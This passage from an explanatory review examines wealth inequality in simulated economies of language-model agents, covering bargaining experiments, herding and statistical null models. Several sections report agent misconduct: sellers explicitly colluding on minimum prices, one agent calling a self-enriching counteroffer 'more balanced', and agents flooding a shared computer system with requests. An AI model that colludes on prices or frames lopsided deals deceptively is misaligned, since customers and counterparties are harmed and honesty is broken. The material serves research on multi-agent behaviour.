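*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger society, which opened to the public in August 2025 and has had tens of thousands of agents. Users created the agents and could give them long-term goals, issue direct commands or chat with them. The agents have to eat, sleep and look after their health, and they make goods in long production chains. A chip, for example, requires a transistor and a circuit board, which require refined metals and silicon, which in turn require ore and fuel.

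Agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. For each good, it holds a stock of units and a reserve of coins, and it keeps the product of the two constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 fish and 300,000 coins, so a fish costs 300 coins. After an agent buys 100 fish, 900 remain, and the reserve must grow to 333,333 coins to keep the product the same. The buyer pays 33,333 coins, or 333 per fish, and the next fish costs about 370. Selling follows the same formula and lowers the price.

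Unlike in the Pokhara town, the market maker here creates new coins when agents sell and removes coins from circulation when they buy. An agent can therefore get richer by selling fish without anyone else becoming poorer, so a rising fortune is not evidence that its owner has taken money from others.

Agents can also earn wages, but the better jobs have strict entry requirements. A cleaner needs no education and has a base wage of 250 coins per hour. A chief executive has a base wage of 1,411 coins per hour and needs an education score of at least 604 and in about the top 6.5% of the population, as well as the best grade of home and a circuit board. An agent gains one point of education for each unit of study, which takes time and energy and sometimes costs money. An AI "mayor" picks from the qualified applicants.

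Fan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.648 between education and wealth (coins plus goods) among 11,856 employed agents. An extra 100 points of education was associated with about 57% more wealth. The median chief executive had 7.97 million coins, about 300 times the median cleaner's 26,000.

Fan and colleagues also list the number of agents in each job and their average wealth, which gives a rough picture of the whole distribution. Cleaners and waiters make up 48% of the employed agents and hold about 4% of the wealth. Principals, hospital directors and chief executives make up 5% of the agents and hold about 39%. If everyone in the same job had that job's average wealth, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.72. The true figure must be higher, because wealth also varies a lot within jobs.

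### How much of this the rules impose

Fan and colleagues write that the existence of the link between education and wealth "is designed", because the rules tie education, housing and jobs together. They regard the way agents sorted themselves into these positions as emergent. The rules guarantee that chief executives are well educated and have high wages, but don't determine which agents study long enough to become chief executives.

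The base wages differ by a factor of less than six, while median wealth differs by a factor of 300. Living costs can turn a moderate gap in wages into a much larger gap in savings. If necessities cost 240 coins per hour worked, a cleaner earning 250 coins per hour saves 10, and a chief executive earning 1,411 saves 1,171, about 117 times as much.

Housing widens the gap further. An hour of work uses 20 units of energy, and an hour of sleep restores 10 units in the worst home and 50 in the best. Leaving aside meals and other activities, an agent can therefore work a third of the time in the worst home and about 70% of the time in the best. Agents also need the best home to make transistors and circuit boards, whose prices rose about tenfold. Those without it could still benefit from rising prices, because apples, which any agent can grow, became 184 times as expensive.

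Wealth therefore compounds here in a way that it does not in the basic Sugarscape. Agents spend coins on lessons and use materials to get a better home, which lets them earn more coins. Home improvements end once an agent has the best home, but agents can keep studying and competing for better jobs.

The correlation of 0.648 may also overstate how much education contributes to wealth. Agents joined at different times, and those that joined earlier had more time to study and save. Age alone could therefore produce a correlation between education and wealth, much as it adds to inequality in Sugarscape. Wealthy agents can also afford more lessons, and an attentive human user might push an agent to gain both education and wealth. Fan and colleagues' statistical model predicts wealth from education alone, so it cannot separate these explanations.

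Education accounts for only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of wealth. Cleaners' mean wealth is 430,000 coins, more than 16 times the median, so a few cleaners must be very rich. Fan and colleagues show an example profile of a stock clerk with an education score of only 31 and 192 million coins, about 24 times the wealth of the median chief executive. This agent may have become rich through trade or manufacturing.

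Researchers could measure the effect of the entry rules by running the same society with every job open to everyone, as a null model. If education and wealth were still correlated, the rules could not be the only cause. Fan and colleagues ran controlled experiments on how the agents planned, but did not change the rules of the economy.

In one of the experiments, eighty agents began with no money, goods or education, and with instructions to build up both wealth and education. They differed only in their assigned personality type. They finished with an average net worth of about 240,000 coins and a standard deviation of 175,000, so large gaps in wealth emerged from an equal start. Agents whose planning software could not split their goal into parallel branches, such as production and personal development, averaged only 164,000 coins.

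These agents had instructions to accumulate wealth, and users could give similar instructions to agents in the public society, so neither case is good evidence of how much wealth language-model agents would pursue if nobody asked them to.

### Societies that measure something else

Simulations with many language-model agents often include money but don't measure who ends up with it. An early example is *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to simulate 100 American households over 20 years. Each month, every agent decided how willing it was to work and what share of its money to spend. Preset rules adjusted wages and prices, and the government taxed income and divided the revenue equally.

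Li and colleagues tested whether the economy as a whole behaved realistically by tracking inflation, unemployment and output. They found, for example, that wages grew more slowly in years of high unemployment, as economists would expect. They did not study the concentration of wealth, which would have required some care because they drew the households' wages from a Pareto distribution matched to American data. A dog walker and an anaesthesiologist in this economy would probably end up with unequal savings even if they made identical decisions.

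*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same economy with several language models and measured the Gini coefficient, among other things. The economies developed differently depending on the model, which fits the results of replacing Qwen in the Pokhara town. *SimCity* (2025) extends the approach with language models that run firms, a central bank and a government. It is also meant to reproduce known patterns in whole economies, and it is not calibrated to real data.

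Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *EconSimulacra*, studied how online attention affects a local business. Thirty households lived on a small grid for nine days while a pizza restaurant advertised a discount on a social network. Sales rose with the number of posts about pizza up to a point, but then the benefit faded because crowding put customers off.

In the Pokhara study, the researchers partly determined the households' attitude to money. A written rule raised an agent's stress when it was short of cash or its assets fell, and the language model received the stress level before it acted. If such an agent held on to its money, the rule would be an obvious possible cause. The study would be easier to interpret if it compared a version that gave agents a reason to worry about money with one that did not.

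*Agentopia* (2026) simulates 100 agents for ten years, about 20 times as long as the longest run in Pokhara. It scores their lives on a "life reward" meant to reflect human well-being, then uses the better-scoring lives to train the language model further. This training improved the agents' well-being in the simulation and the model's performance on role-playing tests. But Regmi and colleagues point out that *Agentopia* doesn't measure the economy as a whole, because it uses coarse time steps and focuses on well-being. Ten years would be long enough to see whether the agents' wealth ranks keep changing or eventually settle, if researchers kept a ledger throughout.

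## Markets in which language-model agents bargain and set prices

Owners in the Pokhara town almost never changed a price, and a formula set the prices in *AIvilization*. In other experiments, language-model agents haggle over each sale or compete on price, so their choices affect who gains. Such a market could concentrate gains if some agents bargain better than others, if sellers keep prices high together, or if buyers all buy from the same few sellers.

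### A stronger bargainer in the same market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and at what prices. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system, where a program gave them turns at random. Nobody could step in or approve a deal.

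Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Afterwards, people exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

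The same people offered the same belongings in all four markets, so the researchers could compare the prices different agents got for the same item. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and for $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Because these averages include both cheap and expensive items, they are better compared with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12. The differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean.

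Because the models were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the model mattered, but it does not show how. The agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities, so part of the $2.68 could come from searching well rather than haggling well. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

A better model gives a price advantage only while others lack it. If both the seller and the buyer switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's switch raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, so the price rises by just 23 cents. Better haggling mostly moves money from one side to the other, but better models could still help everyone if they led to more useful deals.

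The gains from having a stronger model were also too small to make the group very unequal. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets, so the average person took part in 5.7 deals per market. If half of those were sales and half purchases, having Opus instead of Haiku was worth about $14.50 per market. If everyone would otherwise have finished with $100 and half of them had the stronger model, a $14.50 gap between the two halves would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.04.

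### What the users noticed

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were getting worse prices. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

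The survey is weaker evidence than the price data. Of 28 people, 17 preferred Opus, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 78%, and there may be a real preference that the survey was too small to detect. People also had more than price to judge. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and saving $2.45 on it would have mattered little to him.

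If the disadvantage is hard to notice, it could last longer, because people who don't know they are losing money have no reason to pay for a better agent.

Some people had told their agents to bargain hard, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of those instructions and of model capability. In this market, a more capable model brought in more money, but instructions to bargain hard brought in little or nothing. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for this, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less either. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one of them haggled as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout.

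This result may not hold everywhere. Anthropic notes that it is somewhat in tension with 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed. People also chose their own instructions in Project Deal, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

### Trading books

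Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was the more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then went onto a trading floor to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten of the books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their taste.

The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing at random would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent could still often bargain skilfully for the wrong book. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and less because of how they traded.

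The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. These repetitions matter because Project Deal had only two markets with mixed models, so a few odd deals could have influenced its results. However, both experiments used Anthropic's employees and models, and neither group had much reason to treat the other side as an opponent.

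Project Swap provides no evidence about accumulation. Its aim was for everyone to go home with a book to read, so an agent that bargained well got its owner a more enjoyable book rather than more books.

### What would make the advantage compound

Neither experiment let the winners reinvest. If Anthropic repeated Project Deal every week and gave everyone a new $100 each time, people with the stronger model would gain about $14.50 more per week than the others, so their lead would grow steadily but not compound.

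The advantage would compound only if the researchers let agents keep their money and buy goods to resell. Suppose an agent with the weaker model breaks even on such trades. An agent with the stronger model buys the same goods for 12% less and sells them for 13% more, so it turns $88 into $113, a return of 28%. Starting with $100, it has about $380 after ten rounds if it stakes $100 each time and sets the profit aside, or about $1,200 if it reinvests everything.

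This is far more than a real trader in that market could make. People wanted one bike each, so a trader with $1,000 would soon run out of cheap bikes to buy and people to sell them to. The return would also disappear if the others got the stronger model too. A lead in bargaining would have to last, as the differences in returns did in Wossnig's simulated economy, but new models come out every few months.

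An agent could prolong its lead by spending its winnings on a better model, or on more computing time with the same one. It would then bargain better and gain more wealth. A test of this would need to let agents buy models at listed prices, and run for enough rounds to give poorer agents a chance to catch up. It could also vary whether agents learn what others paid for the same goods, since people who see that they are overpaying might upgrade sooner.

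Whether such a spiral would matter to people depends partly on how closely the economy of AI agents is connected to the human one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this permeability in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Project Deal was highly permeable, because people handed over real belongings at the prices their agents had agreed. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it, and they list worse inequality among its risks. They also discuss other designs for agent markets, such as auctions that allocate resources fairly.

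### What agents know about each other

Agents of equal ability can also end up with very unequal gains. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model bargain with each other and varied how much information each copy had about the other's preferences. They tested ten models and told every agent to maximise its own gains.

In one of their games, two agents exchange goods. Each can see what the other has but may not know how much the other values it. An agent with coarse information knows which good the other values more, and an agent with full information knows the exact values.

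Suppose agent A has two units of good X and agent B has two units of good Y. Each unit of X is worth 2 to A and 5 to B, and each unit of Y is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. The best exchange for the pair is to swap everything, but A can do better for itself by offering one X for both units of Y:

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two X for two Y | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| One X for two Y | 6 | 1 | 7 |

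B still gains a little from the second exchange, so it might accept. But A can be sure that B gains only if it knows B's exact values. If A knows only that B prefers X, the offer might leave B worse off and B might reject it, so the obvious proposal is to swap everything. Knowing exact values can therefore help an agent work out how much it can take, and taking more reduces the total.

Several models did make more offers of this kind when they had full information. When the rules gave B more opportunity to gain at A's expense, the average number of such counteroffers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. Other models used exact values mainly to find better exchanges, as this table of total gains shows, in per cent of the maximum:

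| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Exchange of two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
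| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In the exchange game with two goods, the models whose total gains fell under full information were already close to the maximum without it. They had few better exchanges left to find but still had a lot to compete over. The models that gained from full information had been missing good exchanges. With ten goods, good exchanges were harder to find, and full information increased total gains for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, which had lost from it with two goods, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

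In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and a seller's cost is 4. If the buyer bids 8 and the seller asks for 6, they trade at 7 and share a surplus of 6. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 5 and the seller might ask for 9, and they don't trade. With full information, sellers on all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. The agents had only one chance to trade, whereas Gode and Sunder's random traders could bid again after missing a trade, so a second round might recover much of the loss.

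A third game shows most clearly how identical agents can divide gains unequally. A buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a single good, so any deal creates the same total gain. If they can exchange only two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. If the agent naming the price knows the other's limit, it can claim nearly all of the gain. For example, a seller whose cost is 40 can ask for 79 from a buyer who values the good at 80, because the buyer would gain 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

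Erdogan and colleagues let the seller open in half of the negotiations and the buyer in the other half. The table gives the average share of the gains that went to the seller when they reached a deal, in per cent:

| Model | Messages | Information | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Coarse | 68.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Full | 97.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Full | 74.5 | 32.6 |
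| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Full | 98.7 | 17.4 |

With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 took almost everything when it went first and settled for almost nothing when it went second. The same model played both parts, so a difference in greed or skill can't explain the gap. With six messages, the second agent could make its own offers. This made GPT-5.1's deals more even but had much less effect on Grok 4.7's.

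At six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100% but made its deals less fair on average. The researchers scored each deal by 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a split of two to one scores 0.89. The average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is roughly the score of a 95 to 5 split.

An advantage from going first evens out over many deals if the agents take turns opening, but it could add up if one side always opens, as a shop does when it posts prices. However, none of the three games lets an agent carry its gains into the next game.

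Agents sometimes corrected a lopsided deal by talking it over. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer raised that agent's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent, also GPT-5.1, objected, and they settled on a more even split.

### Sellers that stop competing

When several sellers offer the same product, competition should stop any of them from keeping much of the gain from trade. In the standard model, called Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price and customers buy from whoever has the lowest.

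Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit wholesale for a product, and each round 100 customers will buy one unit each if the price is 20 or less. If all four sellers charge 20, each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 250. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 100 customers and makes 900. The others then have to cut their prices too, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 10 and nobody makes much profit.

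Sellers that meet repeatedly can avoid this by all keeping their prices high. A seller that undercuts the others makes 900 once and perhaps nothing after that, while one that keeps its price at 20 makes 250 every round and is ahead after four rounds. With eight sellers, each makes only 125 per round and needs eight rounds to get ahead, so collusion should be harder to maintain in a larger group.

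Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with three to eight agents in a game of this kind. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

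Even without private messages, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny, which they could still see on a public board. A shared price is a sign of collusion when it stays well above the wholesale price and no one undercuts it. Equal prices alone are not proof, because sellers in perfect competition also charge the same price.

The ordinary goal of maximising profit was enough to make the agents behave like this, because in a repeated game high prices earn more than a price war. A human seller might reach the same conclusion, but explicit price agreements are illegal in many countries, and the human would have reason to worry about getting caught.

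Collusion may have been easier because the agents were similar. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Sellers this similar might settle on the same price without discussing it, because each one's first idea is a good guess at what the others will do.

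Similar agents do not always cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all adopted the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same moment and lost much of their reward. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Sellers could likewise start a sudden price war if they all cut their prices in the same round.

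Mixing models from different companies would help separate these explanations. If collusion depends on similarity between the models, a mixed group should find it harder to agree on a price without talking. If it depends mainly on the incentive to avoid a price war, mixing should make little difference. Researchers could also let a new seller enter the market after the others have settled on a high price, since the newcomer could win every customer by charging slightly less.

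Collusion can transfer a lot of money from customers to sellers without making the sellers unequal. In the example with four sellers, each makes 250 per round when they all charge 20, so the Gini coefficient among them is 0. That figure leaves out the customers, who together pay 1,000 more per round than they would at a price of 10.

### Buyers that follow the crowd

Gains can also concentrate because of how customers choose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

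In the new version, language-model agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents took their turns one after another under one of three conditions:

- With no influence, agents saw the titles in random order and nothing about earlier recommendations.
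- With weak influence, they also saw how many recommendations each song had.
- With strong influence, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top.

For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran one population of 1,440 agents without influence, eight populations of 720 with weak influence and eight more with strong influence. Every population started with no recommendations, so any difference between two populations under the same condition had to come from chance and how the agents responded to it.

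A song's market share is its fraction of all recommendations. The Gini coefficient of these shares was higher with strong influence than with none for all 13 models, and higher with weak influence than with none for 12 of them. Influence generally concentrated the recommendations on a few songs, and those songs varied a lot from one population to the next.

Small early leads can last in this kind of system. Suppose two songs are equally good, and by chance one has three recommendations and the other has one. If later agents choose in proportion to these counts, the leader gets the next recommendation 75% of the time, and its expected share stays at 75%. If agents respond more strongly, for example in proportion to the square of the counts, the leader gets the next one 90% of the time, and its share tends to grow until it has nearly all the recommendations.

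Popularity compounded among the agents. With strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to uninfluenced agents did, for all 13 models. With weak influence, this held for 12 of them.

People are also prone to this effect, but they partly recovered from it in the original Music Lab. In 15 of the 16 groups that could see download counts, later choices matched the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones. The agents did not recover consistently, and with strong influence their average change was close to zero. The agents' choices also drifted further from independent judgment than people's did, about four times as far with strong influence and nine times as far with weak influence.

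Hashemi and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these ratios, because people listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. The differences between models are more reliable, since every model had the same task. More capable models generally herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a broad test of ability and its drift from independent judgment was −0.85 with strong influence, and GPT-5 drifted only about as far as people did. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do even better on a task this simple.

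This Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the agents' choices were spread over songs, not what the agents own. The agents had no money and could not get richer by recommending a song or by waiting for others to do so. To turn the concentration of choices into a concentration of wealth, the researchers would have to give each song an owner and pay the owner for each recommendation. If every recommendation paid the same amount, the Gini coefficient of the owners' revenue would equal that of the market shares. Some owners would become much richer than others solely because of the agents' choices.

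Markets for ordinary goods limit herding in ways that a list of songs does not. A popular shop can run out of stock, raise its prices or get too crowded, as the pizza restaurant did in the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues. Any of these would send some customers elsewhere. Sellers of digital goods and online services can often serve one more customer at almost no cost, so herding among buyers' agents would probably concentrate revenue more in those markets than in markets for restaurant meals.

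Buyers' agents can also give an early seller an advantage without copying anyone. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, agents represent customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, question several businesses and then pay one of them. The customers' agents tended to favour the first offer they received, even though they could have waited to compare offers.

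If ten restaurants can fill an order and a customer's agent accepts the first suitable reply, the fastest restaurant gets the sale, even if another is cheaper or better. The order of arrival matters as much as it does when two simulated agents race for the same patch of grain. But a business can buy speed, for example with faster computers, so it could use the money from early sales to reply even faster to later customers. Customers' agents could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a fixed time and comparing them in random order.

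## What a skewed distribution proves about the agents

Speed, luck, a large starting balance and an acquisitive tendency can all put one agent far ahead. A simulated restaurant may win most of the orders because its replies arrive first, without being greedier than its rivals, and a researcher can't tell this from the final balances alone. To find out what the tendency contributes, the researcher needs a null model, which is a simulation without the suspected cause. If the null model produces the same skew, the skew isn't evidence of the tendency.

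### A hundred steps of pure luck

In a very large population of identical agents that start with equal wealth and differ only in their luck, luck can work in two very different ways.

With additive luck, each agent starts with nothing and gains a random amount per step, with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1. If the gains are independent, their means add up and so do their variances. After 100 steps, the mean holding is 100 and the variance is 100, so the standard deviation is 10. The holdings form a bell curve, on which the average gap between two random agents is 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations. That is 11.3 units here. Dividing by twice the mean gives

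Gini = 11.3 / (2 × 100) = 0.056.

With multiplicative luck, each agent starts with 1 unit, and a typical step raises or lowers its wealth by about 10%. More exactly, the natural logarithm of its wealth changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, log wealth has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. An agent one standard deviation above the middle then holds 2.7 times the median, and an agent one standard deviation below holds 0.37 times the median. Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak (2018), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality*, give the Gini coefficient for this process after t steps with a standard deviation of σ per step:

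Gini = erf(σ√t / 2) = erf(0.5) = 0.52.

Here erf is the error function, which is related to the bell curve. The richest tenth of these identical agents hold 39% of the wealth, whatever the average growth rate.

The result is close to the Gini coefficient of 0.503 in Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, where wealth does not compound and agents differ in ability, location and age, so two very different economies can have nearly the same Gini.

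In *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) applied a null model of this kind to business owners. All had equal talent and capital, reinvested everything and drew an independent random return each year. Even so, the share of wealth held by the richest 1%, or by any smaller fraction, approaches 100% over time. In simulations with 100,000 owners and highly variable returns, the richest 1%'s share rose from 40% to 90% in 100 years. Dividing estates between two heirs did little to slow this concentration, but a tax on the largest inherited fortunes stopped it. Fargione and colleagues do not expect wages to stop it, because wages do not grow exponentially.

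Researchers disagree about how well such a model describes real wealth. Fargione and colleagues found that its lognormal distribution fitted American wealth in 1995 better than Pareto's law did, while *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) contrasts the lognormal with an observed distribution that is exponential with a Pareto tail. The disagreement matters little here, because a null model for a simulated economy has to match that economy rather than a real one.

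### One agent with a small edge

One agent in the multiplicative economy might have a slight acquisitive tendency, spending a little less than the others or working a little longer. If this adds 0.01 to its log growth per step (about 1%), the advantage over 100 steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals one standard deviation of luck. With the same luck, the agent ends up 2.7 times as rich as it would have been without the tendency.

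That is a large effect, but it is hard to see in a single run. Compare the agent with one ordinary rival. The gap between their log wealths has a mean of 1. Both agents' luck contributes to the gap, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The chance that the gap is positive is

Φ(1 / 1.41) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The acquisitive agent therefore loses to a given rival about one time in four. In a population of 100 it finishes richest in only about 8% of runs. An observer who picked out the richest agent and called it acquisitive would be wrong in the other 92%.

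Repeated runs can separate the edge from luck. Suppose a researcher runs the economy in pairs, once with the tendency and once without it, and records the difference in the agent's log wealth. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual formula is

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / effect² = 7.84 × 2 / 1² ≈ 16.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula treats the two runs in a pair as independent and the amount of luck as known. A t-test, which estimates the amount of luck from the runs, needs about two more pairs. Under the formula, an edge half as large would need four times as many pairs, or 63.

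Matched seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If the luck in the two runs has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1, and 8 pairs are enough. The reduction would probably be smaller with language-model agents, whose runs match less closely.

The length of a run changes all these figures. In the table, the last two columns describe the agent with the edge in the multiplicative economy:

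| Steps | Gini, additive luck | Gini, multiplicative luck | Chance of beating a given rival | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 64% | 63 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 76% | 16 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 92% | 4 |

Multiplicative luck spreads agents further apart over time, whereas additive luck evens out. An agent's advantage becomes easier to detect with more steps, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps while luck grows only with the square root of that number.

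Compounding increases a tendency's effect on wealth without making the tendency easier to detect. In the additive economy, an agent that gains an extra 0.1 units per step also beats a given rival 76% of the time after 100 steps, and a researcher would also need 16 pairs to detect the tendency. But that agent averages 110 units at the end instead of 100, while a tendency that is equally hard to detect nearly triples an agent's wealth under compounding.

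### Other causes of a skew

Luck is only one of the alternatives to greed. Other features of a simulation can change the distribution of wealth, or the behaviour that leads to it:

- Starting endowments: in the Pokhara town, the Gini was already close to 0.67 at the beginning of the 26-week run.
- Access rules: in *A Simple Mechanism Causing Wealth Concentration*, agents start with equal money but get more chances to trade as they get richer, and wealth concentrates.
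- Beliefs: in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), no agent is better informed than any other, yet the Gini is 0.7, whereas it would be 0 if they had common knowledge.
- Horizon: rank persistence in Pokhara was 0.96 after two weeks but 0.75 after 26.
- Prompt wording: one sentence that called the setting a game cut GPT-4o's attacks from five trials in six to one.
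- Choice of model: replacing Qwen with gpt-oss raised the Gini in Pokhara by 5.8%.

Surprisingly, the access rule does not favour the rich on average. An agent with 2% of the wealth makes about twice as many trades as an agent with 1%, which is just enough to keep both shares steady. The shares diverge by chance. An agent that happens to make more trades than expected ends up with a larger share, and so gets more chances to trade in the next cycle. An agent whose share falls close to zero gets almost no chances to recover.

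Prompt wording and choice of model differ from the other causes because they work through the agents' own decisions. If a model hoards under one wording but not another, the tendency belongs to the model and the prompt together, so anyone who deploys the model with a third prompt has to test that one too.

Some features of a simulation can also make inequality look too low. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the known concerns about language-model agents. If all the agents buy the same goods on the same day, they gain and lose together. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in the multiplicative economy's luck is common to all the agents. Only the remaining quarter creates differences in wealth between them, so the standard deviation of log wealth across agents after 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 1, and the Gini falls from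 0.52 to 0.28 even though the agents are no less acquisitive.

### Which holdings to count together

If an acquisitive tendency comes from a model's training, it will probably affect every agent that runs on that model. The table shows what happens in the multiplicative economy after 100 steps when different fractions of the population have the same edge of 0.01 per step:

| Agents with the tendency | Gini among all agents | Wealth held by those agents |
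|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | – |
| 10% | 0.55 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 73% |
| All | 0.52 | 100% |

The Gini coefficient hardly changes, even though half the population ends up with almost three quarters of the wealth. It is the same when every agent has the tendency as when none does. The affected group's share of wealth is far more informative, but researchers can calculate it only if they record which agents belong to the group.

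Whether holdings are counted by agent, by model or by owner can matter even more. Suppose 100 agents each hold 1 unit of a resource, so the Gini among them is 0. Eighty of them run on one model, and the other 20 run on four other models, five on each. Counted by model, the holdings are 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the Gini is 0.6. If one company owned the 80 agents, counting by owner would show the same concentration.

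The right count depends on the danger. Ownership matters when the concern is who can decide how to spend the money. If 80 different people own the 80 agents, their shared model does not give anyone control over the combined wealth, but a fault in the model, or a habit it learned in training, could affect 80% of the wealth at once. Anthropic's experiment with code-branch names shows how closely copies can agree without contact.

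### Growing a pattern and explaining it

These difficulties are part of an older dispute about what artificial societies can explain. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." On this view, explaining a social pattern requires showing how plausible individual agents could produce it within a realistic time. A statistical formula that predicts the pattern correctly is not an explanation, because it contains no agents.

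A simulation that produces the right pattern is only a candidate explanation for it. Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) explicitly rejects the idea that growing a pattern is enough to explain it, which is how people often read the motto, because a program can produce the right pattern in an absurd way. Several simulations may also produce the same pattern, and Epstein gives the skewed distribution of wealth as an example. Researchers then have to choose between the candidates with new data or experiments on individual behaviour.

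Epstein also allows designers to put whatever they need into a model, but says the model can explain only what it generates. By this standard, the Pokhara simulation does not explain the town's initial inequality. At most, it explains the small changes that followed.

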